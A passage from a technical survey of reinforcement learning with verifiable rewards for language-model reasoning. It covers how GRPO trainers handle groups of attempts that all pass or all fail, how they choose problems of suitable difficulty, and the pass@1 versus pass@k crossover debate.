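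*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for concentrating training on medium-difficulty problems. Dynamic sampling does this relative to the training set, but ordinary GRPO has the same imbalance, since the groups that dynamic sampling discards wouldn't have changed the model anyway. Rejection sampling with the same number of attempts per problem favors easy problems instead, as *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out. A problem the model solves 90% of the time supplies 18 times as many passing attempts as one it solves 5% of the time.

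A trainer who tracks progress using only the groups that remain after filtering will overestimate success on hard problems and underestimate it on easy ones. With groups of eight, the rare mixed groups have an average pass rate of 13% for a problem with a 1% success probability, and 87% for a problem with a 99% success probability. Measuring progress accurately requires the verdicts from before filtering or a separate set of test problems.

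Some methods try to give hard problems more influence. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantage of correct attempts at problems that the model rarely solves. This makes better use of the passes that the model finds, but it can't help with groups that contain none. *Reinforce-Ada* varies the number of attempts, so that a difficult problem gets more chances to produce a pass before the trainer stops sampling it.

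## Learning from groups without disagreement

A trainer can keep a zero-variance group instead of discarding it, and get a learning signal from something other than differences between the group's verdicts. Some methods use the model's uncertainty about each token or its earlier results on similar problems. Others add information, such as a hint or an error message. Several of these methods have outperformed ordinary GRPO, but few studies compare them with discarding the groups when both use the same amount of compute.

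### What eight failures convey

The simplest approach is to give every attempt in an all-fail group an advantage of −1. *Know What You Know* (2026) starts from this value and scales it by how uncertain the model was.

One objection is that a penalty doesn't teach the model what to do instead. When training makes a token less likely, the other tokens at that step share the lost probability, and those that were already likely gain the most. After a penalty for counting positions from one, the model may therefore count from zero, or it may make another mistake.

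If the model sometimes solves a problem, the penalty raises its success probability p when averaged over many groups. The mean score vector of failed attempts is −∇p / (1 − p), so an advantage of −1 gives an average update of ∇p / (1 − p). If the model never solves the problem, p and its gradient are both zero, so the penalties average to zero and any single group adds only noise.

Failed attempts also contain correct work. Yu and colleagues had a language model judge each step of solutions to 500 MATH problems without seeing whether the final answers were right. It judged 51.5% of the steps in failed solutions to be correct. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) tested the effect of penalizing failed attempts in groups that also contained correct ones, making one GRPO update per question, always from the same starting model. The penalties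 sometimes limited how much more likely the correct responses became, but they weren't always harmful.

### Weighting the penalty by uncertainty

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, give different tokens different advantages. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups unchanged. In zero-variance groups, it uses the entropy H of the model's choice at each token, which is 0 when the model is certain and rises as more tokens become plausible. If H_max is the highest entropy in the attempt, the advantage of a token is

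α · H in an all-pass group

−α · (H_max − H) in an all-fail group

The main experiments set α to 0.1. Suppose the highest entropy in each of eight failed attempts is 3. A token with an entropy of 0.1 gets an advantage of −0.29, one with an entropy of 2 gets −0.10, and one with an entropy of 3 gets 0. If all eight attempts had passed, the same tokens would get +0.01, +0.20 and +0.30.

The two rules differ because high-entropy tokens often mark places where the reasoning could take another path. After a success, RL-ZVP reinforces these tokens more than routine text. After a failure, it penalizes them less, so that the model can keep exploring from the same points. The largest penalties go to tokens whose probability was close to 1, but they have less effect than their size suggests, because the slope of such a token's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores is close to zero.

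Le and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH and Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO's problems. They measured accuracy over eight attempts per problem on six mathematics benchmarks: Minerva, AMC 2023, MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench. On average, RL-ZVP scored 2.8 points higher than GRPO with the smaller model and 5.2 points higher with the larger one. The largest gain was 8.61 points, from 49.59% to 58.20%, for the larger model on OlympiadBench. When they trained that model on a different set of 20,000 problems, the gain was only 1.2 points on OlympiadBench and 3.2 points on average.

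For most benchmarks, the researchers reported each method's best score during training, which tends to overstate performance. The OlympiadBench scores came from the final models.

Further tests with the smaller model show how sensitive the method is. On three of the benchmarks, GRPO averaged 46.8% and RL-ZVP 49.9%. Using only the all-pass groups gave 47.8%, and using only the all-fail groups gave 47.3%. With plain advantages of +1 and −1, the average was 46.9%, almost the same as GRPO's. These advantages were larger than most of RL-ZVP's, which may have contributed to the poor result. Changing α to 0.05 removed the gain, and changing it to 0.3 reduced accuracy to 45.8%.

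RL-ZVP may also reward a style of writing. In a zero-variance group, the verdict determines only the sign of the advantages, and the model's uncertainty at each token determines their size. Models trained with RL-ZVP wrote longer responses, with more planning and checking. Le and colleagues consider this a sign of better reasoning, but it could also result from rewarding the words that introduce such passages. The higher benchmark scores are better evidence that the method improves reasoning, because the benchmark checkers ignore style.

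*Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compares whole attempts by the model's confidence in them. Its method, LENS, penalizes a failed attempt more if the model assigned its tokens a higher typical probability, then subtracts the group's mean reward. Suppose this probability is 0.9 for four of eight failed attempts and 0.6 for the other four. LENS gives them rewards of −0.125 and −0.0625, which become advantages of −0.031 and +0.031 after the mean is subtracted. It also multiplies the influence of all-fail groups by 0.25.

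The four less confident failures therefore become more likely. *CoRPO* (2025) objects to the same effect with graded rewards, arguing that a failed attempt should never get a positive advantage for being less bad than the rest of its group. Feng and colleagues reply that penalizing confident mistakes encourages the model to explore less likely alternatives. On MATH, LENS raised the pass@1 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 54.1% to 56.6% and its pass@16 from 72.7% to 75.3%, averaged over two runs. LENS also changes the rewards in mixed groups, but the researchers found a strong improvement from the all-fail groups alone.

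### Keeping groups or discarding them

Le and colleagues compared RL-ZVP with dynamic sampling in two ways. They first gave both methods a similar number of attempts, then let dynamic sampling continue until it had made as many updates as RL-ZVP. The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks.

| Method | 1.7B model, percent | Attempts | 8B model, percent | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
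| GRPO | 31.1 | 172,000 | 49.9 | 541,000 |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9 | 172,000 | 55.1 | 541,000 |
| Dynamic sampling, similar attempts | 30.6 | 172,000 | 35.1 | 827,000 |
| Dynamic sampling, equal updates | 32.9 | 422,000 | 49.6 | 2,859,000 |

With the smaller model, RL-ZVP led dynamic sampling by 3.3 points when both methods used the same number of attempts. RL-ZVP also made more than twice as many updates, so the total computation wasn't equal. The gap fell to 1 point when dynamic sampling used about 2.5 times as many attempts.

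The larger model's score of 35.1% is weak evidence about the value of discarding groups. This model initially solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch, so dynamic sampling needed about 50 times as many attempts to fill each batch with mixed groups. Dynamic sampling used up its allowance after 32 updates, while RL-ZVP made 1,056. Starting with easier problems would have avoided much of this extra sampling. Comparing the methods after the same number of updates is more informative. RL-ZVP led by 5.5 points in that comparison, with less than a fifth of the attempts.

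### Comparing a group with earlier results

A trainer can also compare the verdicts with the model's past success rate. Suppose the model has usually solved the odd-numbers problem 25% of the time. Eight failures are then worse than expected, and subtracting the past rate from each score of 0 gives an advantage of −0.25. If all eight attempts passed, each would get +0.75. If the model has never solved the problem, the past rate is zero, and eight more failures still provide no signal.

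*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a stored pass rate for each problem and samples only one attempt at a time. *SPO++* (2026) describes how to store this rate as counts of passes and failures, so 3 passes and 9 failures give a rate of 0.25. Before adding a new result, the trainer reduces both counts by a factor that depends on how much the model has changed, so older results matter less. Both methods then standardize the advantages across the batch, so each advantage also depends on the other problems in the batch.

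*BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) groups similar problems into clusters and stores the average reward and its variance for each cluster. It combines these with the current group's mean and variance. Its confidence weight w is close to 1 when the cluster's statistics look reliable and falls as they become less certain.

In an all-fail group, the current mean and variance are both zero. If μ is the remembered success rate, each attempt has the advantage

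−√w · √(μ / (1 − μ))

With μ at 0.25 and w at 0.8, each of the eight failed attempts gets an advantage of −0.52. If all eight had passed, each would get +1.55. With w at 1, the advantage after eight failures would be −0.58, the same as GRPO gives a failed attempt when two of eight pass.

Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 500 iterations, with 16 problems per iteration and eight attempts at each. BV-Blend averaged 51.7% over six mathematics scores, compared with 45.5% for GRPO. Fixing w at 0.5 reduced BV-Blend's average to 43.7%. Chang and colleagues conclude that past results help only if the trainer weights them by their reliability. But setting w to 0.5 instead of 1 shrinks the advantages in zero-variance groups by only 29%, so the method's effect on these groups doesn't fully explain why the whole gain disappeared.

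Zero-variance groups probably aren't the main source of the gain either. If p is 0.05 and the remembered rate is exactly right, about 66% of groups of eight fail completely, and each contributes 0.05 · ∇p / 0.95 on average. Together, these groups supply only 3.5% of the average update, and mixed groups supply almost all the rest. BV-Blend also changes the advantages in mixed groups, which may matter more.

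Sharing a record within a cluster creates another risk. If the model solves most problems in a cluster but never solves one, every failure on that problem gets a large penalty, even though the attempts don't show how to improve. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that BV-Blend provides little signal when both the current group and its cluster contain almost no successes.

### Reference solutions and hints

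If the model never solves a problem, someone else's solution can serve as the correct example. Adding it to eight failed attempts makes a mixed group of nine, in which GRPO would give the added solution an advantage of +2.83 and each failed attempt −0.35.

Training on the reference solution is difficult because the model didn't write it, which makes the training off-policy. GRPO usually corrects for attempts from an older version of the model by dividing the new probability by the old one. For a human solution, the old probability is unknown and the new one may be tiny. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) say in *Off-Context GRPO* that training directly on expert solutions distorts the model's own style of reasoning and requires additional measures to stay stable.

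Such training can still work well. In the comparison by Chang and colleagues, LUFFY, a 2025 method that also learns from outside solutions, averaged 50.1%, or 51.0% with longer training. Both scores were above GRPO's 45.5% but slightly below BV-Blend's, even though BV-Blend used no outside solutions.

A trainer can instead show the model the beginning of a solution and let it write the rest. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) supplements each hard problem with a short opening from a human solution and an instruction to build on it. It trains on both the original problem and the version with the hint. If all eight attempts at the original problem fail, they still have zero advantage. If two of eight attempts succeed with the hint, those two get an advantage of +0.75 and the other six get −0.25.

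Qu and colleagues tested POPE on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which solved fewer than half of DAPO's problems even with 32 attempts at each. The model trained with POPE solved 10% more of a set of hard training problems than the model given standard training, measured by pass@16. On recent competition problems, it reached up to 58% on pass@1 and 83% on pass@16, compared with 48% and 77% for the base model. The researchers attribute the improvement without hints to the model's ability to follow instructions and revisit earlier steps, which makes its reasoning with and without the hint more similar.

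Agrawal and colleagues object that this transfer isn't guaranteed. The usual update makes a response more likely when the hint is present, but users will give the model the problem without it. Their method, OC-GRPO, multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its probability without the hint to the probability it had with the hint when the model generated it. This gives little credit to solutions that merely copy the hint and preserves most of the credit for those the model could have written without it.

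Suppose the model passes 1% of the time without the hint and 25% with it. On average, the correction multiplies the advantage of a pass by 0.04 and that of a failure by 1.32. In the group of eight attempts, the advantage of a pass changes from +0.75 to about +0.03, and that of a failure from −0.25 to about −0.33.

If the correction applies to whole responses, the average update is ∇p, the same as without hints. Hints make passes common, so the trainer doesn't have to wait for a rare success, and the correction gives each pass less weight. The actual method corrects each token separately and limits the ratios, so its average update is only approximately ∇p.

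OC-GRPO scored 3.9 points higher than GRPO on average with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It also outperformed GRPO on models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, where using hints without the correction did worse than GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues recommend the shortest hint that produces some successes, because longer hints make the correction noisier.

*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) objects that expert solutions are expensive to collect for large training sets. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) argues that a fairly small collection of correct solutions is enough. The model learns to continue from the opening parts of these solutions instead of imitating them.

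Checkable sub-questions can also serve as hints without revealing any part of the solution. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) prepares these questions in advance. If fewer than half of the eight attempts at a problem pass, the trainer samples eight more with the sub-questions included. An attempt that answers the first two of four sub-questions correctly but then makes a mistake earns 0.25. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 55.8% with GRPO to 65.9% with SCOPE-RL. GRPO had at least as large a budget for updates, but SCOPE-RL also sampled a second group for each difficult problem.

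### Error messages

A code checker can usually provide more information than a pass/fail verdict. For the program that counted positions from one, it could report that the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12 but gave 1. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which turns such messages into advantages for individual tokens.

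After a failed attempt, the trainer gives the same model the problem together with the error message. The model doesn't write a new program. It recalculates the probability of each possible token at every point in the old one, and the advantage of a token is

log(probability with the message / probability without it)

Suppose the program starts counting at one, and the error message reduces the probability of that choice from 0.6 to 0.15. The token for one then gets an advantage of −1.39. If the probability of starting at zero rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the token for zero gets an advantage of +1.10, even though the program didn't contain it. A group of eight failed attempts can therefore show the model what to write instead, and each attempt has its own token advantages. Recalculating probabilities takes much less time than generating new attempts.

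Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 LiveCodeBench problems. They used a random half of each problem's tests for feedback during training and all of the tests for the final score. SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Because the model was scored on the same problems it trained on, these results don't measure how well it would solve new ones.

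The result comes from the model's own correct solutions as well as from error messages. SDPO's standard instructions show the model a passing solution from another attempt in the group, and use an error message only when there isn't one. In a shorter comparison, training reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with the model's own solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. If that comparison followed the same rule, the difference of 5.7 points between the last two scores came from groups where every attempt failed.

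Hübotter and colleagues also applied SDPO to individual problems that the original model solved less than 3% of the time even with 64 attempts. SDPO kept updating the model from feedback on its failed attempts. It needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of success, whereas GRPO would have learned nothing until an attempt passed.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret the feedback. It did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but its advantage generally grew with model size. Training also became unstable if the copy of the model that read the feedback changed as quickly as the model being trained. Updating that copy more slowly raised the best accuracy from 36.1% to about 50%.

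*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found no benefit from error messages when a 120-billion-parameter model learned to write fast programs for graphics processors. Self-distillation scored 26.3% with feedback from running the programs and 30.4% without it. It scored higher without feedback in all three runs, although the scores varied widely between runs. These tasks also rewarded speed, so the model had more than a pass/fail signal to learn from. The researchers suggest that feedback might help smaller models more, but Hübotter and colleagues found the opposite across the sizes they tested.

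## Choosing problems of suitable difficulty

A trainer can also avoid many zero-variance groups by choosing which problems the model attempts. The best problems are those the model solves only some of the time. Some trainers order the problems by difficulty before training begins, while others predict at each step which problems suit the current model. With the same number of attempts, predicting suitable problems usually leads to higher accuracy than choosing problems at random, but the gain is often only a point or two.

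### Why success rates near one half are attractive

A binary reward with success probability p has variance p(1 − p). The variance is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. It falls to 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and to about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, use this variance as a measure of how much a model can learn from a problem. Their argument starts from the objective of maximizing reward minus a KL penalty with weight β. To build the best possible model under this objective, one would multiply the starting probability of every passing response by e^(1/β) and then rescale all probabilities so that they sum to 1. The KL divergence between the starting model and this ideal one, a measure of how much the two differ, is

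log(1 − p + p · e^(1/β)) − p/β

If p is 0 or 1, all responses have the same verdict, so the rescaling cancels the multiplication and the divergence is zero. For other values of p, Bae and colleagues argue that the divergence is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), a bound that is highest at p = 0.5. They conclude that models can learn the most from problems of medium difficulty.

The expression p(1 − p)/(2β²) is a good approximation only when β is large. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, the exact divergence is 0.120, slightly below the minimum of 0.125 that the expression supposedly guarantees. Trainers normally use much smaller values of β, for which the exact divergence is largest on harder problems. At β = 0.1, it is 6.7 for a problem with p = 0.1, 4.3 for p = 0.5 and 0.9 for p = 0.9. Even the exact divergence measures how far the model is from the ideal one, not how much a single update achieves.

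A firmer reason to prefer medium difficulty is that it makes mixed groups more likely. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) point out in *ThinkPrior* that GRPO's squared advantages add up to the same total in every mixed group, whether one attempt passes or four. By this measure, a problem's expected contribution depends only on how often its groups are mixed. Groups of eight attempts are mixed 99% of the time at p = 0.5, 94% at 0.3 and 57% at 0.1, so a fairly wide range of pass rates is almost as good as 0.5.

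The idea of choosing problems of suitable difficulty is older than RLVR. Bae and colleagues trace it to the zone of proximal development, an educational theory that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they have mastered. In 2018, Florensa, Held and colleagues applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning by generating goals that were neither too easy nor too hard for simulated robots.

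### Filtering by success rate

Bae and colleagues sample 16 attempts at each problem and keep the group only if its pass rate lies between a lower and an upper threshold. They start with the problems the model has attempted least often and stop once they have kept 16 groups. Dynamic sampling is the loosest version of this filter, discarding only groups in which all attempts pass or all fail.

They tested the filter on Qwen2.5-3B, after first training the model on 1,100 worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

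| Pass rates kept | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|
| All (ordinary GRPO) | 26.3 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 |

With the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, ordinary GRPO reached 39.6%, and keeping pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 raised this to 41.8%.

Filters that removed only easy or only hard problems did worse than ordinary GRPO, at 23.8% to 25.9%. Removing only the all-fail groups lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and removing only the all-pass groups lowered it by 2.1, yet removing both raised it by 1.0. This is hard to explain because neither kind of group gives GRPO a signal about correctness, though both could still affect training through the rewards for format and language. Differences of one or two points may therefore be noise. The steady improvement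 as the thresholds narrow is more convincing than any single comparison.

A narrow filter discards many groups that GRPO could have used. For the odd-numbers problem, where p is 0.17, 95% of groups of 16 contain both passes and fails, but only 12% have a pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7. Bae and colleagues found that models trained with the narrowest filter exceeded ordinary GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many updates. But filling each batch required so many extra attempts that training could take longer overall.

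### Fixed curricula

A curriculum can avoid this waste by sorting the problems before the main training starts, classically from easy to hard. Bae and colleagues tried this with difficulty measured either by a larger model or by the model they were about to train. Average accuracy was 27.8% with the larger model's ordering and 26.7% with the other, compared with 26.3% for ordinary GRPO and 29.8% for their own filter with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8.

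A staged curriculum updates the training set a few times during the run. In Polaris, a 2025 method, the current model attempts the whole training set at each stage, and the trainer removes problems that have become trivial or are still too hard. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used Polaris to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 1,000 steps on DAPO's mathematics problems. The trained model averaged 38.7% on five benchmarks and took 584 processor hours to train, compared with 37.9% and 528 hours for ordinary GRPO.

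Zhao and colleagues object that the model keeps changing between stages, so the difficulty estimates lag behind it. The estimates are also noisy from the start. When Chakma and colleagues repeated the same evaluation on an unchanged model, labels from 8 to 16 attempts per problem agreed only 63% to 73% of the time. They project that 90% agreement would take 242 attempts per problem.

*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) reports that moving to moderately harder problems can improve performance, but that increasing the difficulty further brings no reliable benefit.

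Updating the problem set more often can keep the problems closer to the model's ability. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a curriculum that replaces science questions the model has mastered with harder ones throughout training. A model trained this way on 13,100 questions per pass through the data outperformed one trained on 100,000 randomly chosen questions per pass.

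### Predicting the result before sampling

An adaptive curriculum estimates each problem's success probability, p, from earlier results, then selects only the most promising problems for further attempts. A simple way to estimate p is to keep a Beta distribution for each problem, which describes how likely each value of p is.

Suppose a trainer knows nothing about the odd-numbers problem and treats all values of p as equally likely. This corresponds to a Beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 1. Each pass adds 1 to a, each failure adds 1 to b, and the estimate of p is a/(a + b). After eight attempts with two passes, a is 3 and b is 7, so the estimate is 0.3.

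The trainer then needs the chance that another group of eight will be mixed. If p were exactly 0.3, it would be 0.94. But p may well be lower or higher, and values near 0 or 1 make a mixed group less likely. Averaging over the whole distribution gives

1 − [a(a + 1)…(a + 7) + b(b + 1)…(b + 7)] / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)…(a + b + 7)]

With a = 3 and b = 7, the score is 0.87. It was 0.78 before the first attempt and would have been 0.47 after eight failures. A trainer who picks the problems with the highest scores would choose this one first, then one with no attempts, then one with eight failures.

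The simplest predictors use only a problem's own reward history. GRESO, a 2025 method, skips problems whose earlier groups had zero reward variance, but only with some probability, so the model still attempts them occasionally.

*Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also predicts how a problem's status changes between the times the language model attempts it. Its method, DPS, assigns each problem one of three states: all attempts fail, some pass, or all pass. A hidden Markov model estimates the probability of moving from each state to the others, and DPS applies these probabilities even at steps when the language model doesn't attempt the problem.

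For example, suppose a mixed problem has a 70% chance of staying mixed at the next step, a 20% chance of becoming all-pass and a 10% chance of becoming all-fail. An all-pass problem has a 10% chance of becoming mixed again, and an all-fail problem has a 20% chance. If a problem's last group was mixed, the predicted chance that its next group will be mixed is 70%. If the model doesn't attempt the problem at that step, the prediction for the following step falls to 53%. DPS chooses the problems with the highest predictions, and in many of the experiments about 90% of the chosen groups were mixed.

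These methods have no information about a problem that the model hasn't attempted yet. ThinkPrior gets its first estimate from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which makes 16 attempts at each problem before training. The trainer gives these results the weight of only about four attempts, because they come from a different model. If the smaller model passes 4 of its 16 attempts, *a* starts at about 1 and *b* at about 3. Passes and failures during training then update these numbers as before.

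*FADE* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) separates the model's ability from a problem's difficulty. If p is the probability that the model solves a problem, the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the model's ability at the skills the problem requires minus the problem's difficulty. FADE infers 32 such skills from the problems' text. Suppose a problem has a difficulty of 2.1 and the model's relevant ability is 1.0. The log-odds are −1.1, so p is 0.25. If results on similar problems raise the ability estimate to 2.0, the predicted p rises to 0.48, even though the model hasn't attempted this problem again.

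The table compares the four methods against dynamic sampling and uniform sampling, which chooses problems at random. Duncun and colleagues supplied the results for GRESO and FADE, and used FADE to make the predictions for GRESO's selection rule. Accuracy is an average over five mathematics benchmarks, except for ThinkPrior, where it is accuracy on MATH-500.

| Method | Model | Training problems | Attempts saved against dynamic sampling | Accuracy, percent | Dynamic sampling | Uniform sampling |
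|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRESO | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath, 150,000 | none (equal budgets) | 39.1 | 38.8 | 37.0 |
| DPS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH | 75% | 52.1 | 52.0 | 48.6 |
| DPS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH | 75% | 63.1 | 62.4 | 59.3 |
| ThinkPrior with dynamic sampling | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, 250 | 11% | 60.5 | 60.5 | 54.5 |
| FADE with GRESO's rule | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath, 150,000 | none (equal budgets) | 41.2 | 38.8 | 37.0 |

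DPS has the clearest savings, because it matched dynamic sampling with a quarter of the attempts. ThinkPrior saved about 875 attempts per run, but it first needed 4,000 attempts from the smaller model. Each of those takes less compute, and a trainer can reuse them in later runs with the same problems.

The results for FADE and GRESO warrant more caution. Duncun and colleagues state a budget of 1.44 million attempts, but the settings they list give only about 0.92 million. With those settings, uniform sampling wouldn't reach every problem even once. Methods that rely on earlier results for the same problem would therefore have little data to use, while FADE can learn from similar problems.

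### Stale estimates and neglected problems

All of these predictors use results from earlier versions of the model. Suppose the model passed 20 of its first 80 attempts at a problem, so a is 21 and b is 61, and has since learned to solve it every time. After two all-pass groups, the estimate of p has risen only from 0.26 to 0.38. The predictor now ranks the problem higher than before, although the problem no longer provides a signal.

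ThinkPrior adds up results in this way. Compared with a version that started without the smaller model's results, it cut the share of zero-variance groups in the first ten steps by 55%, but it wasted slightly more attempts over a full run on the 250 problems. DPS gives older results less weight. When Mao and colleagues removed this discount, both the predictions and the trained model got worse. Using only the latest result also did worse, because the result from a single group is too noisy.

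Duncun and colleagues argue that no single discount can work well. In a run they analyzed, a problem's success rate changed substantially within about 100 steps, but the ranking of problems that required the same skill stayed similar for hundreds of steps. In their test, FADE's ranking correlated at 0.82 with the success rates from eight fresh attempts, compared with 0.64 for DPS.

A low estimate can also become permanent, because a problem that the trainer never chooses produces no new results to correct it. On 21 of 76 useful problems, ThinkPrior's smaller model succeeded either every time or never, which put those 21 near the bottom of the initial ranking. In one run, the trainer had chosen 69 of the 76 by step 30, so most of these errors didn't last.

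In *LEEPS*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that DPS kept returning to a narrow part of the training set. Mao and colleagues had anticipated this objection. DPS discounts old results, so its predictions for neglected problems drift back towards equal chances for all three states, and it eventually tries them again. They also found that its predictions were only slightly less accurate for rarely chosen problems than for others. LEEPS instead reserves part of each batch for problems that are new or whose last group had zero variance. It chooses among them using the model's results on problems with similar internal representations. With the same number of attempts, it scored 1.0 point higher than DPS on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.7 points higher on a 7-billion-parameter one.

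A trainer who could predict p perfectly still wouldn't know how useful a problem is. A problem with p = 0.5 may closely resemble hundreds of others, while one with p = 0.01 may teach a widely useful method. A curriculum that favors medium difficulty would have ranked the *Manufactoria* puzzles last because the model initially solved none of them, yet it later learned to solve them almost every time. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore scores a task's downstream potential separately from whether the learner can currently solve it.

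### Training on one level of difficulty

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tests the preference for medium difficulty directly. The researchers sorted problems by how often a model solved them in eight attempts, then trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on each set. Medium problems produced the largest gains, easy problems produced smaller but steady ones, and hard problems, which the model had failed all eight times, helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together worked best, and adding the hard problems made the results worse.

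However, the boundary between medium and hard problems matters. In another experiment, the researchers kept every problem that the model solved at least once in two, four or eight attempts. Allowing more attempts added harder problems to the training set and almost always improved the result. Difficult problems therefore seem useful as long as the model occasionally solves them, though some of the gain could come from the larger training set.

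To see why hard problems were unreliable, the researchers trained models on single problems, ten from each difficulty level. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on MATH-500. Some hard problems also improved it, but many reduced it sharply, sometimes below the untrained model's accuracy. This is probably because a rare pass can come from a guess or a faulty shortcut, and GRPO gives a single pass among eight attempts a large advantage. In an ordinary run, other problems would dilute the effect of one bad example.

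The researchers also tracked patterns in the models' internal activity that they associated with different kinds of reasoning. Easy problems strengthened the patterns for direct answers and basic calculation but weakened those for deliberate reasoning. Medium problems strengthened the patterns for both calculation and multi-step reasoning.

These results don't show that problems with very low success rates are harmful in general. The model had failed each hard problem only eight times, so the hard set probably included some problems it can occasionally solve, some it never solves, and some with wrong answer keys.

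### Adaptive and uniform sampling with equal compute

Adaptive choice usually beats uniform sampling when both use the same number of attempts, but how much it helps depends heavily on the model and the training problems. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, DPS beat uniform sampling by 3.6 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 3.8 with the larger one. When Liang and colleagues tested DPS with Qwen2.5-Math models on DAPO's problems, the gains were only 1.1 points with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.6 with 7 billion. LEEPS beat uniform sampling by 2.1 and 2.3 points.

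One likely reason for the difference is that MATH was too easy for Mao and colleagues' models. The larger one solved 87% of MATH-500 before training, so choosing problems at random would have produced many groups in which every answer passed. An adaptive method can help more in that situation than when the training set already suits the model.

Choosing problems with a poor predictor can work worse than choosing them at random. Duncun and colleagues tested PCL, which trains a separate network to predict success. PCL averaged 35.0% accuracy, compared with 37.0% for uniform sampling. Sha and colleagues found that GRESO scored 52.5% on MATH-500, while uniform sampling scored 54.5%. Their run was short and averaged fewer than two groups per problem, so GRESO had little history to use.

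Methods that make equal numbers of attempts can still use different amounts of compute. The predictions take almost no compute, but in experiments by Mao and colleagues, DPS runs took 19% to 30% longer than uniform ones because the better-trained models wrote longer responses. Zhao and colleagues compared the processor hours used by GRPO and their own method, DEPO, which trains a small language model to predict from a problem's text how often the main model will solve it. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DAPO's problems, DEPO averaged 39.4% using 530 hours, while GRPO averaged 37.9% using 528. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO led by only 0.3 points, using 782 hours to GRPO's 776.

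Few of these comparisons include enough runs to measure small differences reliably. Sha and colleagues ran ThinkPrior and the version without the smaller model's results 16 times each. ThinkPrior clearly reduced the number of early zero-variance groups, but its average score on MATH-500 was 0.7 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.2 to +3.5 points for the difference.

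## Does training raise pass@1 and lower pass@k?

Suppose that training raises a model's success probability from 0.30 to 0.90 on one problem and lowers it from 0.02 to 0.001 on another. The average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45, but the average pass@100 falls from 0.93 to 0.55. Before training, the model was already practically certain to solve the easier problem within 100 attempts, so improving on it adds almost nothing to pass@100. The chance of solving the harder problem within 100 attempts drops from 0.87 to 0.10. The trained model has the higher average pass@k only up to k = 6.

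Researchers call such a reversal a crossover. Several groups have seen crossovers when comparing public RLVR models with their base models, but they disagree about how many are real and what a real one implies about the model's abilities.

### The evidence from April 2025

*DeepSeekMath* had reported a similar pattern in 2024 for one model on two benchmarks. Yue and colleagues made a much broader comparison. They compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public set of models trained with GRPO using correctness rewards on GSM8K and MATH. They sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem on six mathematics benchmarks.

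The trained models led when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Two other trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but also fell behind as k grew. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its SimpleRL-Zoo version solved 19, all among those 23.

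Yue and colleagues interpret this as sharpening, meaning that training concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce. As further evidence, they measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's responses. These were about as predictable for the base model as the more typical of its own, but the test covered only two problems.

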